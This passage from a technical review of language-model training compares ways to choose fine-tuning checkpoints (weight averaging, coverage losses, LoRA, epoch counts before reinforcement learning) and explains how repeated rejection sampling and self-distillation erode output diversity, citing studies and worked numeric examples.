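$$w_{\text{avg}} = \delta\, w_{\text{early}} + (1-\delta)\, w_{\text{late}}$$

The early checkpoint was taken after one epoch, and δ was one half. The result is a single model that takes no more compute to run than either of the originals. It had a higher pass@1 than the late checkpoint and a higher pass@k than the early one.

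A simple case suggests why averaging can do what temperature can't. In a linear model, averaging the weights averages the logits. Suppose each of two problems has one right and one wrong answer, and the early checkpoint slightly favors the right answer to both:

| | Success rate, problem 1 | Success rate, problem 2 | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
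| Late checkpoint | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.84 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.96 |

The average stays fairly confident where the checkpoints agree and is less confident where they disagree. Raising the temperature instead would move the late checkpoint's two success rates toward one half by equal amounts, leaving pass@1 at 0.50. This is only an analogy, because real networks aren't linear in their weights, but Dang and colleagues found that averaging checkpoints lowered both the mean error and the variance between problems.

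The averaged Gemma model did 5 to 7 percent better than the last SFT checkpoint on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, when the answer was selected from several sampled solutions by majority vote or with a reward model. Its lead grew with the number of samples. Reinforcement learning from the averaged weights also reached higher accuracy with less data than starting from the last checkpoint or from an earlier one with the best pass@4.

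The effect was weaker in a more realistic setting. Dang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for five epochs on OpenThoughts, a set of 114,000 math, science and coding questions with responses by DeepSeek-R1. On 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, pass@k never fell but grew more slowly from about the third epoch, while pass@1 kept rising at the same rate. Averaging the third-epoch checkpoint with the last one still improved both scores, but 30 problems are too few to say by how much.

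The base model can also serve as the early checkpoint in an average. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on math for either 2 or 32 epochs and then applied the same reinforcement learning to both. The longer run cut next-token entropy from 0.184 to 0.024. The 32-epoch model scored higher before reinforcement learning (an average of 10.0 percent over eight tests, against 9.1) but lower afterward (14.9 against 17.0). Averaging its weights equally with the base model's raised the final score to 17.0.

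Averaging improved an overtrained checkpoint, but only to the level reached by stopping at two epochs. The result also depended on the proportions, and putting 60 percent of the weight on the overtrained model gave a final score of 15.8. Liu and colleagues raised this to 17.5 by also resetting the neurons most responsible for overconfident predictions to their base-model values. The model with the reset neurons scored only 5.4 percent before reinforcement learning, so choosing by accuracy at that point would have ruled out the best candidate.

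### Limiting confidence during training

Instead of stopping early, a developer can make the loss stop pushing once the model is confident enough. Chen and colleagues propose direct coverage optimization, which maximizes the chance that the reference answer appears at least once in N draws. If p is the probability the model gives that answer, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln\left(1 - (1-p)^N\right)$$

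Its gradient is that of cross-entropy multiplied by

$$F = \frac{N p\,(1-p)^{N-1}}{1-(1-p)^N}$$

With N = 64, the multiplier is 0.72 when p is 0.01, 0.13 when p is 0.05 and 0.008 when p is 0.1. Training on an answer therefore nearly stops soon after its probability passes 1/N, when it already appears in most sets of N draws. SED-SFT also weakens the push toward confident predictions, but it works on single tokens, while this method uses the probability of the whole answer.

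When the model writes out its reasoning, many different solutions lead to the same answer, so the developer has to estimate p by sampling. After five epochs of such training, the new loss gave a pass@64 of 64.3 percent, up from 60.9 percent with cross-entropy, but it lowered pass@1 from 9.9 percent to 7.8 percent. This tradeoff makes sense only for someone who will sample dozens of answers and can check them.

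Chen and colleagues also found that easy problems hurt pass@256 the most. Near the end of the first epoch, further training on the easiest level of problems lowered it, even though the model had not seen those particular problems before. Dropping easy problems from later epochs would be a simple alternative to a new loss, though they didn't test it.

### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) limits how a model can change instead of how long it trains. It freezes each weight matrix W and learns only a correction:

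$$W' = W + \gamma A B$$

A and B are thin matrices, and γ is a fixed scale. The matrices share an inner dimension r, the rank, which sets the size of the correction. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix and a rank of 16, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on about 110,000 programming examples and counted the different programs among 50 attempts at each HumanEval problem. The base model wrote the most different programs, the fully fine-tuned model wrote the fewest, and the LoRA model was in between. The order was the same for correct and incorrect programs. However, the count treats two programs as different even if they differ only by a single space.

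The extra programs didn't solve more problems. Full fine-tuning had a higher pass@k than a rank-256 adapter up to about 64 attempts, and beyond that the two were equal. Smaller adapters were also less accurate. A rank-16 adapter scored 36 percent on HumanEval after four epochs, while full fine-tuning's best score was 50 percent. LoRA's clearer advantage was that its programming models forgot less, as measured by tests of common sense and science. Even that advantage depends on the settings, since *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports cases in which LoRA forgot more.

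LoRA also doesn't prevent collapse in a long run, so a developer who uses it to save memory still has to choose when to stop training. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) used rank-128 adapters throughout, and one of their models still lost nearly half its entropy between the first and sixth epochs.

### When more epochs help

Stopping after two epochs would be too early for long reasoning traces. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) fixed the number of training updates at 51,200 and varied how often the Olmo 3 7B base model saw each example. They averaged scores over two years of AIME and a set of graduate-level science questions, with 16 attempts per AIME problem and 4 per science question.

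| Epochs | Different examples | Accuracy | Solved at least once | Training tokens predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 | 40.1 | 75.7 |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5 | 63.8 | 92.2 |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8 | 73.7 | 100 |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4 | 71.5 | 100 |

The model that had memorized 1,600 examples solved far more problems in repeated attempts than the one that had seen 51,200 examples once. Much of this gain came from finishing more answers, so the result may not contradict what Cobbe and colleagues found, though it appears to. After one epoch, the model finished only 24 percent of its answers before reaching the length limit, compared with 89 percent after 32 epochs. An unfinished solution counts as a failure however original it is, so pass@k can rise because the model has learned to finish, even while its finished solutions become more alike. The experiment doesn't separate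 these two effects.

Training for too many epochs also reduced accuracy. A smaller Qwen3 model, with 4 billion parameters, solved at most about 51 percent of problems, after 16 epochs, and only 38 percent after 128. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest stopping when the model predicts nearly all its training tokens correctly. That is sensible for long reasoning traces, but for stories or advice it would mean training until the model had memorized one response to every prompt.

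In *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained base models on only 2,000 short passages of fiction until the training loss was close to zero. On unseen text, the average probability that Llama 3.1 8B gave its top token rose from 48 to 74 percent, and entropy fell from 3.47 to 1.46. Its greedy text still improved, and human raters judged its longer continuations at least as good as the original author's in 43 percent of comparisons, up from 26 percent.

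This is consistent with the evidence on narrowing, because the two findings concern different kinds of variety. Before hyperfitting, the models tended to get stuck repeating the same sentence. Hyperfitting stopped this, which increased variety within each text, and it also reduced the worst cases of overlap between texts written from different openings. Greedy decoding gives one continuation per prompt before and after training, so it can't show whether repeated samples have become more alike. Carlsson and colleagues didn't compare repeated samples for one prompt, where such low entropy would be a warning sign.

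Hyperfitting sharpens a model's output distribution and also changes which tokens it ranks first. In *Beyond Temperature*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2026) lowered the temperature of a TinyLlama model that had not been hyperfitted until its entropy matched that of the hyperfitted version. The share of distinct words in its text stayed at 0.40, compared with 0.68 after hyperfitting, which had changed the model's top choice at 43 percent of positions. Training can put a better answer first while removing most of the probability from the rest. This may be good for a product that always decodes greedily, but it is bad for sampling many answers. Which answer ends up first is also partly accidental, because Carlsson and colleagues got noticeably different predictions by shuffling the same training data.

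### Reinforcement learning after a long SFT run

In a simplified setting, where a model chooses among several equally good options and one bad one, Dang and colleagues proved that reinforcement learning doesn't restore the diversity that SFT removed. Without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, two standard algorithms eventually put all the probability on a single good option. Whichever good option happens to be rewarded early becomes more likely, so it gets sampled and rewarded again. With the penalty, one of the algorithms keeps the good options in their starting proportions, so a narrowed model stays narrow. Real training covers many prompts that affect one another, so the result may not carry over, but it is a reason for caution about relying on reinforcement learning to restore diversity.

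Experiments consistently show that SFT scores are a poor guide to the best starting point for reinforcement learning. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, trained hundreds of models and found that eight epochs of SFT gave better math scores than two before reinforcement learning, but visibly worse scores after it. In one set of runs, the SFT score explained only 43 percent of the variation in final scores. Pass@k at a large k and the loss on held-out reasoning examples predicted final scores much better.

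Pass@k can miss the problem, though. Aphale and Liu trained two coding models for between one and about six epochs, with three runs at each length, and gave them identical reinforcement learning:

| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 1 epoch | 5.8 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy before reinforcement learning | 0.227 | 0.120 |
| Pass@1 before | 15.1 | 18.7 |
| Pass@10 before | 66.3 | 70.0 |
| Best pass@10 during reinforcement learning | 80.6 | 48.1 |

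Before reinforcement learning, only entropy indicated which checkpoint was the better starting point. During reinforcement learning, the longer-trained checkpoint's success rate fell to about 2 percent in one run. At that rate, only 15 percent of groups of eight attempts contain a correct one, so the model learns nothing from most groups. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, the other model tested, started with success rates of 35 to 41 percent and improved slightly from every checkpoint.

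The size of the Qwen gap is uncertain. The table shows it at its largest, 32 points. In a final test with 128 samples per problem, the same model still led, but by about 4 points (pass@10 of 59.7 versus 55.3 percent), and both models scored lower than before reinforcement learning.

Stopping too early also causes problems. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026), reinforcement learning collapsed when it started from the first or sixteenth epoch of SFT, but not from the eighth, even though the sixteenth-epoch checkpoint had a higher pass@1 than the eighth. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning worked poorly until SFT had lowered the training loss enough.

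### A procedure for choosing a checkpoint

1. Save a checkpoint after every epoch, and several during the first epoch if the dataset is large.
2. Draw the same number of answers from each checkpoint on a fixed set of held-out problems. Record pass@1, pass@k for the k that users will draw, and the share of answers that finish.
3. For stories and advice, score the variety of content among acceptable answers instead of pass@k.
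4. Average the latest useful checkpoint with an early one, try early shares of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and score the results in the same way.
5. Choose the checkpoint or average that does best at the intended number of draws.
6. If reinforcement learning comes next, sample eight attempts at each of its prompts and count the prompts with both right and wrong attempts. Measure entropy as well, then make a short trial run from the best two candidates.

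Step 4 is the least certain for open-ended writing, because the averaging experiments used tasks with checkable answers. But it takes minutes to try, and a bad average does no harm if the developer scores it before using it.

In this invented example, a developer trains a model for eight epochs and tests it on four equal groups of math problems, from easy to very hard. For simplicity, every problem in a group has the same success rate.

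| Checkpoint | Success rates, easy to very hard | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Prompts with mixed results in 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 1 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05 | 28% | 87% | 75% |
| Epoch 3 | 0.80, 0.45, 0.12, 0.03 | 35% | 81% | 67% |
| Epoch 8 | 0.96, 0.61, 0.02, 0.01 | 40% | 61% | 37% |
| Average of epochs 1 and 8 | 0.90, 0.55, 0.11, 0.04 | 40% | 83% | 61% |

Pass@1 alone favors epoch 8, even though most of its gains are on problems that the model could already solve within a few attempts, and it has nearly stopped solving problems in the two harder groups. The averaged checkpoint matches epoch 8's pass@1 and recovers most of the lost pass@16. If users will always draw sixteen answers and check them, epoch 1 is still slightly better, with a pass@16 of 87 percent.

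For reinforcement learning, the developer would drop epoch 8, since little more than a third of its prompts would give mixed results. Epoch 1 has the most mixed prompts but the lowest accuracy, while the averaged checkpoint is more accurate but has fewer mixed prompts. There is no published rule for weighing the two, so the developer makes a short trial run from both checkpoints and continues with the one whose pass@1 rises without a fall in pass@16.

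## Repeated rounds of rejection sampling and self-distillation

A developer with many problems and few written solutions can have the model write its own training data. In rejection sampling, the model answers each problem several times, and the developer fine-tunes it on only the answers that pass a check. The fine-tuned model can then write the next round's data. Each round also reproduces the model's existing tendencies, so a loss of variety that looks harmless in one round can become serious after five.

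### The loop

1. Sample k answers to each training problem from the current model.
2. Keep the answers that pass a check, such as a known final answer, a set of program tests or a judge's rating.
3. Fine-tune on the accepted answers.
4. Start again with the new model.

Without step 2, this is plain self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own unfiltered output. In 2023, Yuan and colleagues formalized the version with a check and only one round as rejection sampling fine-tuning, according to *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (2026).

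*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced an early version of the loop for written reasoning, using GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. GPT-J scored 60.0 percent on multiple-choice commonsense questions after fine-tuning to give answers directly. It scored 68.8 percent after the loop, although it trained on only the 70 percent of questions for which it had found a correct answer. Problems the model never solves contribute no training data, so the model stops improving when it can't solve any new ones.

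Repeated rounds of rejection sampling and self-distillation can remove hard problems from the training data, as well as rare answers to problems the model still solves. Researchers use "tail" for both, but a remedy for one loss may not fix the other.

### How hard problems drop out

Suppose the model solves one problem 90 percent of the time and another 5 percent of the time, and the developer samples eight answers to each. On average, the easy problem yields 7.2 accepted answers and the hard one 0.4, so the easy problem supplies about 95 percent of the training data even though both were sampled equally. The hard problem contributes nothing 66 percent of the time (0.95⁸).

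*Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling* (Ding, Xi and colleagues, 2024) describes repeated rounds of fine-tuning on four base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The first round used supplied solutions, and later rounds used the models' own correct ones. Compared with the supplied solutions, the models' solutions were shorter, covered easier problems and contained fewer unlikely words. Most of the improvement came in the first round, and progress stopped after the third. With only one or two samples per problem, three of the four models ended up worse than they had been after training on the supplied solutions.

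Adding a supplied solution for every problem the model had failed to solve improved accuracy at every number of samples the researchers tried. This suggests that the absence of those problems from the training data had limited the models, though the added solutions could also have helped simply by being better written.

Newer models that take images as well as text show the same pattern. In *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing*, Guo, Xi and colleagues (2025) ran five rounds of self-improvement on about 8,000 visual math problems with Qwen2-VL-7B. The original data was balanced across five levels of difficulty, but the easiest level made up 51 percent of the model's accepted answers and the hardest made up almost none. Problems the model always solved made up a larger share of the data each round.

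The benefit of sampling more answers per problem disappeared by the fifth round. Accuracy with sixteen samples was 3.9 points higher than with four after one round, but 0.4 points lower after five.

### How rare answers drop out

Now suppose every answer passes the check. The model answers the instrument question with the careful writers' proportions, the developer samples at a temperature of 0.7, and the next model learns the sampled proportions perfectly. Each round raises the probabilities to the power 1/0.7 and rescales them:

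| Rounds | Piano | Ukulele | Recorder | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.004 | 0.21 |

Five rounds have the same effect as sampling the original model at a temperature of 0.17. "Recorder" has almost disappeared, even though the developer has rejected nothing and the students have made no mistakes.

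Sampling at a temperature of 1 with no cutoff avoids this particular loss of diversity. The training data then follows the model's own output distribution, so the cross-entropy update is zero on average.

*Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) tested how far ordinary training departs from this ideal. In each of five rounds, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered 3,000 trivia questions once each and was then trained on its unfiltered answers. The standard loop sampled at temperature 1, but only from the most likely tokens that together held 95 percent of the probability, and made two training passes over the answers. The table shows how much next-token entropy the model kept on the answers it generated.

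| Version of the loop | Kept per round | Kept after four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80% | 40% |
| No cutoff | 86% | 54% |
| One pass instead of two | 94% | 79% |
| No cutoff and one pass | 100% | 101% |

Repetition caused most of the loss of diversity. The cutoff's effect also grows over the rounds, because any token with at least 95 percent of the probability becomes the only choice, and the share of positions with such a token rose from 73 percent before training to 90 percent after five rounds. The version with both changes was run only once, but its entropy stayed flat, as expected if the average update is zero.

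This test measured entropy rather than the number of different answers, and its short trivia answers are very different from stories or proofs. But it does show that benchmark scores can easily fail to reflect the change, since the standard loop removed 60 percent of the entropy while accuracy on a separate multiple-choice test fell only from 57.3 to 56.7 percent.

A model can lose variety even when the average update is zero. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) proves that repeated self-distillation still lowers entropy on average. The result also holds if training lowers the probability of every sampled answer instead of raising it.

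Simple resampling shows how random changes can reduce diversity. Suppose that in each round the model learns the exact proportions of the different answers among M samples for a prompt. The chance that two draws differ then falls by a fraction 1/M per round, on average. With eight samples, a 62 percent chance drops to 32 percent over five rounds. If the model instead pools 3,000 answers to similar prompts, the loss is negligible. Whether training on one response per prompt does harm also depends on whether the model pools answers across prompts or memorizes them.

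*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) shows that if each model trains on a fixed number of samples from the previous one, only one answer eventually remains, even if the number is large and every model fits its data exactly. Once an answer is missing from one generation's sample, no later generation can recover it. The chance that an answer is the one that remains equals its original share, which for recorder is a fifth. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) found that the time until a word disappears grows roughly in proportion to how often it occurred in the original text.

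Shumailov and colleagues also trained OPT-125m, a small language model, on Wikipedia text and then on successive generations of its own continuations. Later generations produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability. They also produced some text that the first model would never have produced, so errors accumulated as the range of ordinary text narrowed. The experiment used beam search, which favors the most probable text, so it probably overstates how fast the output would narrow with ordinary sampling.

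Some loops narrow the model on purpose, which Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) call sharpening in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. In their simplest SFT version, the model writes N answers to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one the model gave the highest probability. With eight samples, the answer kept for the instrument question is piano 99.6 percent of the time after one round. The method makes sense for math if the model's most likely solution tends to be right, but it is a poor way to choose among several good answers. Huang and colleagues prove that it works when the starting model gives good answers enough probability.

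Entropy loss can compound in a similar way during self-distillation from correct demonstrations. The teacher is a version of the student, so it loses whatever entropy the student loses, as Zucchet and Linderman point out.

### Whether the loop only removes errors

Repeated rounds of rejection sampling can make even a model's correct answers less varied, so filtering out wrong answers does not fully explain the loss of diversity. In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) put Mistral-7B through repeated rounds, drawing 50 answers per problem and keeping those that matched the known final answer. Accuracy on grade-school math rose from 61.8 to 68.9 percent. They scored correct and incorrect samples separately and found that both groups became less varied over the rounds in their wording, their embeddings and the equations they used.

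Removing errors can't by itself make the correct answers more alike. Part of the fall in the wording and equation scores may come from having more correct answers per problem, since larger sets tend to contain a higher share of repeats. Average embedding distance also fell, and it doesn't have that bias.

Wu and colleagues also looked at problems that the first-round model got wrong on its single most likely attempt but a later model got right. The first-round model solved nearly all of them when given up to 64 attempts. Guessing would produce the same result on five-option questions, but on math and code the result suggests that the later rounds mostly made the model choose answers it could already produce.

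Repeated rounds are easier to defend when the check on solutions is reliable. In *Mind the Gap: Examining the Self-Improvement Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had Qwen-1.5 models judge their own solutions to grade-school math problems. For the 7-billion-parameter model, pass@k rose over the rounds for small k and fell for large k. Checking solutions against known answers instead eliminated the fall, but using a stronger, still imperfect judge did not.

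Repeated rounds can make a correct answer rarer if the judge accepts a common wrong answer more often. Suppose the model gives the right answer 20 percent of the time and a popular wrong one 80 percent, and the judge accepts 60 percent of the right answers and 90 percent of the wrong ones. Each round multiplies the odds of the right answer by two thirds. After five rounds, the model gives the right answer about 3 percent of the time.

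A model trained over repeated rounds on solutions checked against an answer key can keep its ability to solve problems while its correct solutions become more alike. That may be acceptable to someone who needs only one correct answer. Stories and advice have no answer key, so every round depends on a judge's taste. An earlier study described in *No Model Required* (2026) found that repeated training on generated text harmed creative tasks the most, and that variety of sentence structure fell fastest.

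### Quotas and extra samples

Most remedies for losing hard problems change how many answers each problem contributes. The table shows their effect on the earlier pair of problems, which had success rates of 90 and 5 percent.

| Rule | Hard problem's share of the data | Chance it contributes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all accepted answers from eight samples | 5% | 66% |
| Keep at most four per problem | 9% | 66% |
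| Keep at most one per problem | 25% | 66% |
| Repeat accepted answers until each solved problem has eight | 25% | 66% |
| Draw one extra sample for every failure | 9% | 44% |
| Draw 64 samples of the hard problem | 31% | 4% |

A quota can rebalance the problems the model has solved, but it can't add solutions to unsolved problems. Repeating a lone solution eight times also encourages the model to memorize it, which tends to make its answers to that problem less varied. Drawing more samples is the only rule here that finds new solutions, but the number needed rises quickly. Matching the easy problem's 7.2 accepted answers would take 144 samples.

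Guo and colleagues compared several of these rules with eight samples per problem. After five rounds, average accuracy over three tests was 41.0 percent for the ordinary loop, 41.8 with at most four answers per problem, 42.8 with repetition and 42.5 with one extra sample per failure. All three improvements were small, and the ranking could easily change on another run. The scores came from one greedy answer per problem, so they don't show whether repetition made the answers less varied.

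A developer with spare computing time would probably do best to start with a cap of about four and draw extra samples for problems with no accepted answer. A problem still unsolved after 64 samples needs a method other than further sampling.

### Hints

A hint can help a model reach a solution it would almost never find alone. Zelikman and colleagues gave GPT-J the correct answer and asked it to write reasoning that led to it. They removed the hint before training so that the example looked like an unaided solution. Using hints raised the share of commonsense questions that yielded training examples from 70 to 87 percent, and accuracy rose from 68.8 to 72.5 percent. On grade-school math, accuracy rose only from 10.1 to 10.7 percent.

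Sampling at a higher temperature instead made the models worse, because more of the accepted answers reached the right result by bad reasoning. A temperature that preserves the range of a model's outputs can therefore require a stricter check on its answers.

Ding and colleagues compared several kinds of help on problems that the model solved less than half the time. These are the results for Llama3-8B, with accuracy averaged over the three kinds of math problem used in training:

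| Help on hard problems | Samples drawn | Problems solved at least once (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 240,000 | 68.6 | 36.9 |
| Up to 64 extra samples | 850,000 | 86.4 | 38.2 |
| Up to 128 extra samples | 1,260,000 | 88.7 | 37.6 |
| The final answer | 310,000 | 98.5 | 38.7 |
| A full solution | 290,000 | 99.8 | 39.1 |
| Feedback from a 70-billion-parameter model | 310,000 | 97.3 | 39.3 |
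| Part of a solution, revealed step by step | 320,000 | 90.2 | 41.6 |

Partial solutions were the hints that gave the best accuracy on three of the four models, even though they left more problems unsolved than the other hints did. Models given a full solution tended to skip steps in their own. Covering nearly every problem is therefore a weak goal if the new solutions are poor.

Hints can also reduce the variety of answers to a single problem, because if every attempt starts from the same supplied solution, the accepted answers may all follow its method. Nobody measured this effect here. When a problem has several supplied solutions, it makes sense to use different ones for different attempts and to reveal only as much as the model needs.

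### Near-duplicates and requests for something different

Removing near-duplicates raises the share of rare answers rather than the share of hard problems. Suppose the developer draws eight answers to each of many instrument prompts at temperature 1 and keeps one copy of each instrument per prompt. Piano appears at least once for 99.6 percent of prompts, ukulele for 94 percent and recorder for 83 percent. Their shares of the training data become 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, which are more even than the careful writers' proportions.

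This correction is strong and applies equally to mistakes. If the model wrongly answers "drill" once in a thousand times and the check always accepts it, one round nearly triples that answer's share, and five rounds raise it to 11 percent. A gentler rule, such as keeping at most two or three answers of each kind, would lower the risk. The developer also needs to compare answers by their methods or recommendations rather than their wording.

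Filtering can only keep solutions that the model wrote, so Fithian, Skobelev and Han (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, prompted the model for alternatives. Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrote five programs for each problem in sequence. From the second program on, its prompt contained its earlier attempts and a request for a different solution. The researchers then removed those attempts from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on all five programs without checking them for correctness. They trained a control model on five independent attempts per problem.

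| Benchmark | Pass@100 before training | Change, independent attempts | Change, attempts written in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 85.1% | +0.7 | +10.8 |
| MBPP+ | 74.9% | +1.8 | +12.5 |
| DS-1000 | 50.7% | −3.4 | +12.4 |

The working programs also differed more in structure. On problems the researchers had kept out of training, pass@100 rose by 7 to 17 points, so the model hadn't just memorized extra solutions. Pass@1 fell by about 2 points on the first two benchmarks and 6 on DS-1000, which covers data science.

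Asking the model for something different is the most promising way to make a loop's data more varied without another teacher, but Fithian and colleagues tested only one round. Repeating that request without checking the answers could push later rounds toward strange or broken programs. In a loop, I would check the answers and use the plain prompt for at least some attempts.

### Restarting each round from the base model

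Zelikman and colleagues, Ding and colleagues, and Guo and colleagues all trained a fresh copy of the original model on each round's data to limit overfitting. Restarting keeps confidence from building up in the weights across rounds. Two of those groups found that hard problems still drop out, because the new model learns from the previous model's answers. In the temperature calculation, restarting has no effect because the narrowing is in the data.

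*Break Step* (2026) tested this more directly. A quality filter kept half of each model's 4,200 continuations, and a fresh copy of the base weights was trained on that half for one pass. All the base models in these loops lost variety of wording. StableLM and Granite models were among the fastest to lose it, and SmolLM2-1.7B was the slowest. The runs reused one random seed in every generation, which may have made the loss worse.

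Restarting is still a sensible default, since it takes little more compute than continuing from the last checkpoint, but it needs to be combined with a change to the data.

### Keeping human data or adding a fresh teacher

Human-written answers put a floor under the rare ones. Suppose a fixed part of each round's data comes from the careful writers and the rest from the current model, sampled at a temperature of 0.7. After five rounds, a perfect student would have these proportions:

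| Human share of each round's data | Piano | Ukulele | Recorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.004 |
| One tenth | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| One half | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.15 |

With one tenth human data, recorder's share cannot fall below 2 percent however many rounds follow, but the outputs can still narrow a lot.

Shumailov and colleagues found that OPT-125m became only slightly worse at predicting real text when they kept 10 percent of the original data. The loop with original data also trained for more passes than the loop without it, so the comparison isn't exact. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) cites several studies in which the error stayed bounded when developers added generated data to the original data instead of replacing it.

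Human data can also raise a model's entropy too much. When Sumit and colleagues replaced half of each round's answers with reference answers, entropy rose by 31 percent per round, but this did not mean the model had regained good alternatives. On the multiple-choice test, it became much less confident than its accuracy warranted.

Earlier rounds are an easier source of old data. Accepted answers from round one are more varied than those from round five, so a developer should keep them, especially the only known solutions to hard problems. These answers can't restore anything the model lost before the first round.

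A new teacher can restore diversity if it gives different answers. When one tenth of the data comes from the careful writers, recorder's share stays at or above 2 percent. The same amount of data from the narrow teacher, which recommends recorder 2 percent of the time, guarantees a share of only 0.2 percent. Adding a new aligned model every round may therefore add little on questions where such models favor the same answers. A new teacher is more likely to help on hard problems, by solving them or judging the answers. In tests by Song and colleagues, filtering the same model's answers improved accuracy more when a more capable model judged them.

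### When to stop

As in a single SFT run, accuracy alone won't show when to stop, so the developer needs other measurements after every round.

| Stop if | What happened in an experiment |
|---|---|
| Pass@k falls at the number of answers users will draw | In Song and colleagues' loop, it fell at large k while it rose at small k |
| Correct answers to a fixed set of prompts become more alike | Wu and colleagues found this on all three of their measures |
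| Solutions to the hardest problems become much shorter | In Guo and colleagues' loop, they lost 56.5 percent of their length in five rounds |
| The judge's accepted answers are hardly more accurate than the rest | In Song and colleagues' loop, filtering gained almost nothing after two or three rounds |
| Accuracy falls on related problems outside the loop | Wu and colleagues trained on grade-school math and saw accuracy fall on algebra |

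At the start of Guo and colleagues' loop, harder problems had longer solutions. By the fifth round, the hardest problems had the shortest solutions, averaging 136 tokens. Changes in solution length on hard problems are easy to overlook. Some shortening may be useful, so a few of these solutions are worth reading before stopping the loop.

Entropy should be tracked alongside a second measurement, such as gradient size. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), entropy rose from 0.41 to 1.29 in one run that collapsed, and gradient size more than doubled. Both fell in a run that didn't collapse. A sharp rise in both is a reason to inspect the samples immediately, though no single measurement reliably predicted final performance.

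It is reasonable to plan for at most two or three rounds and to run a fourth only if the measurements still look good. The developer should compare each round's model with the model from before the loop, not just with the previous round's, because losing 20 percent of the entropy per round may look tolerable but leaves only about 40 percent after four rounds. When a warning sign appears, the developer should return to the last good checkpoint and change the data before sampling again.
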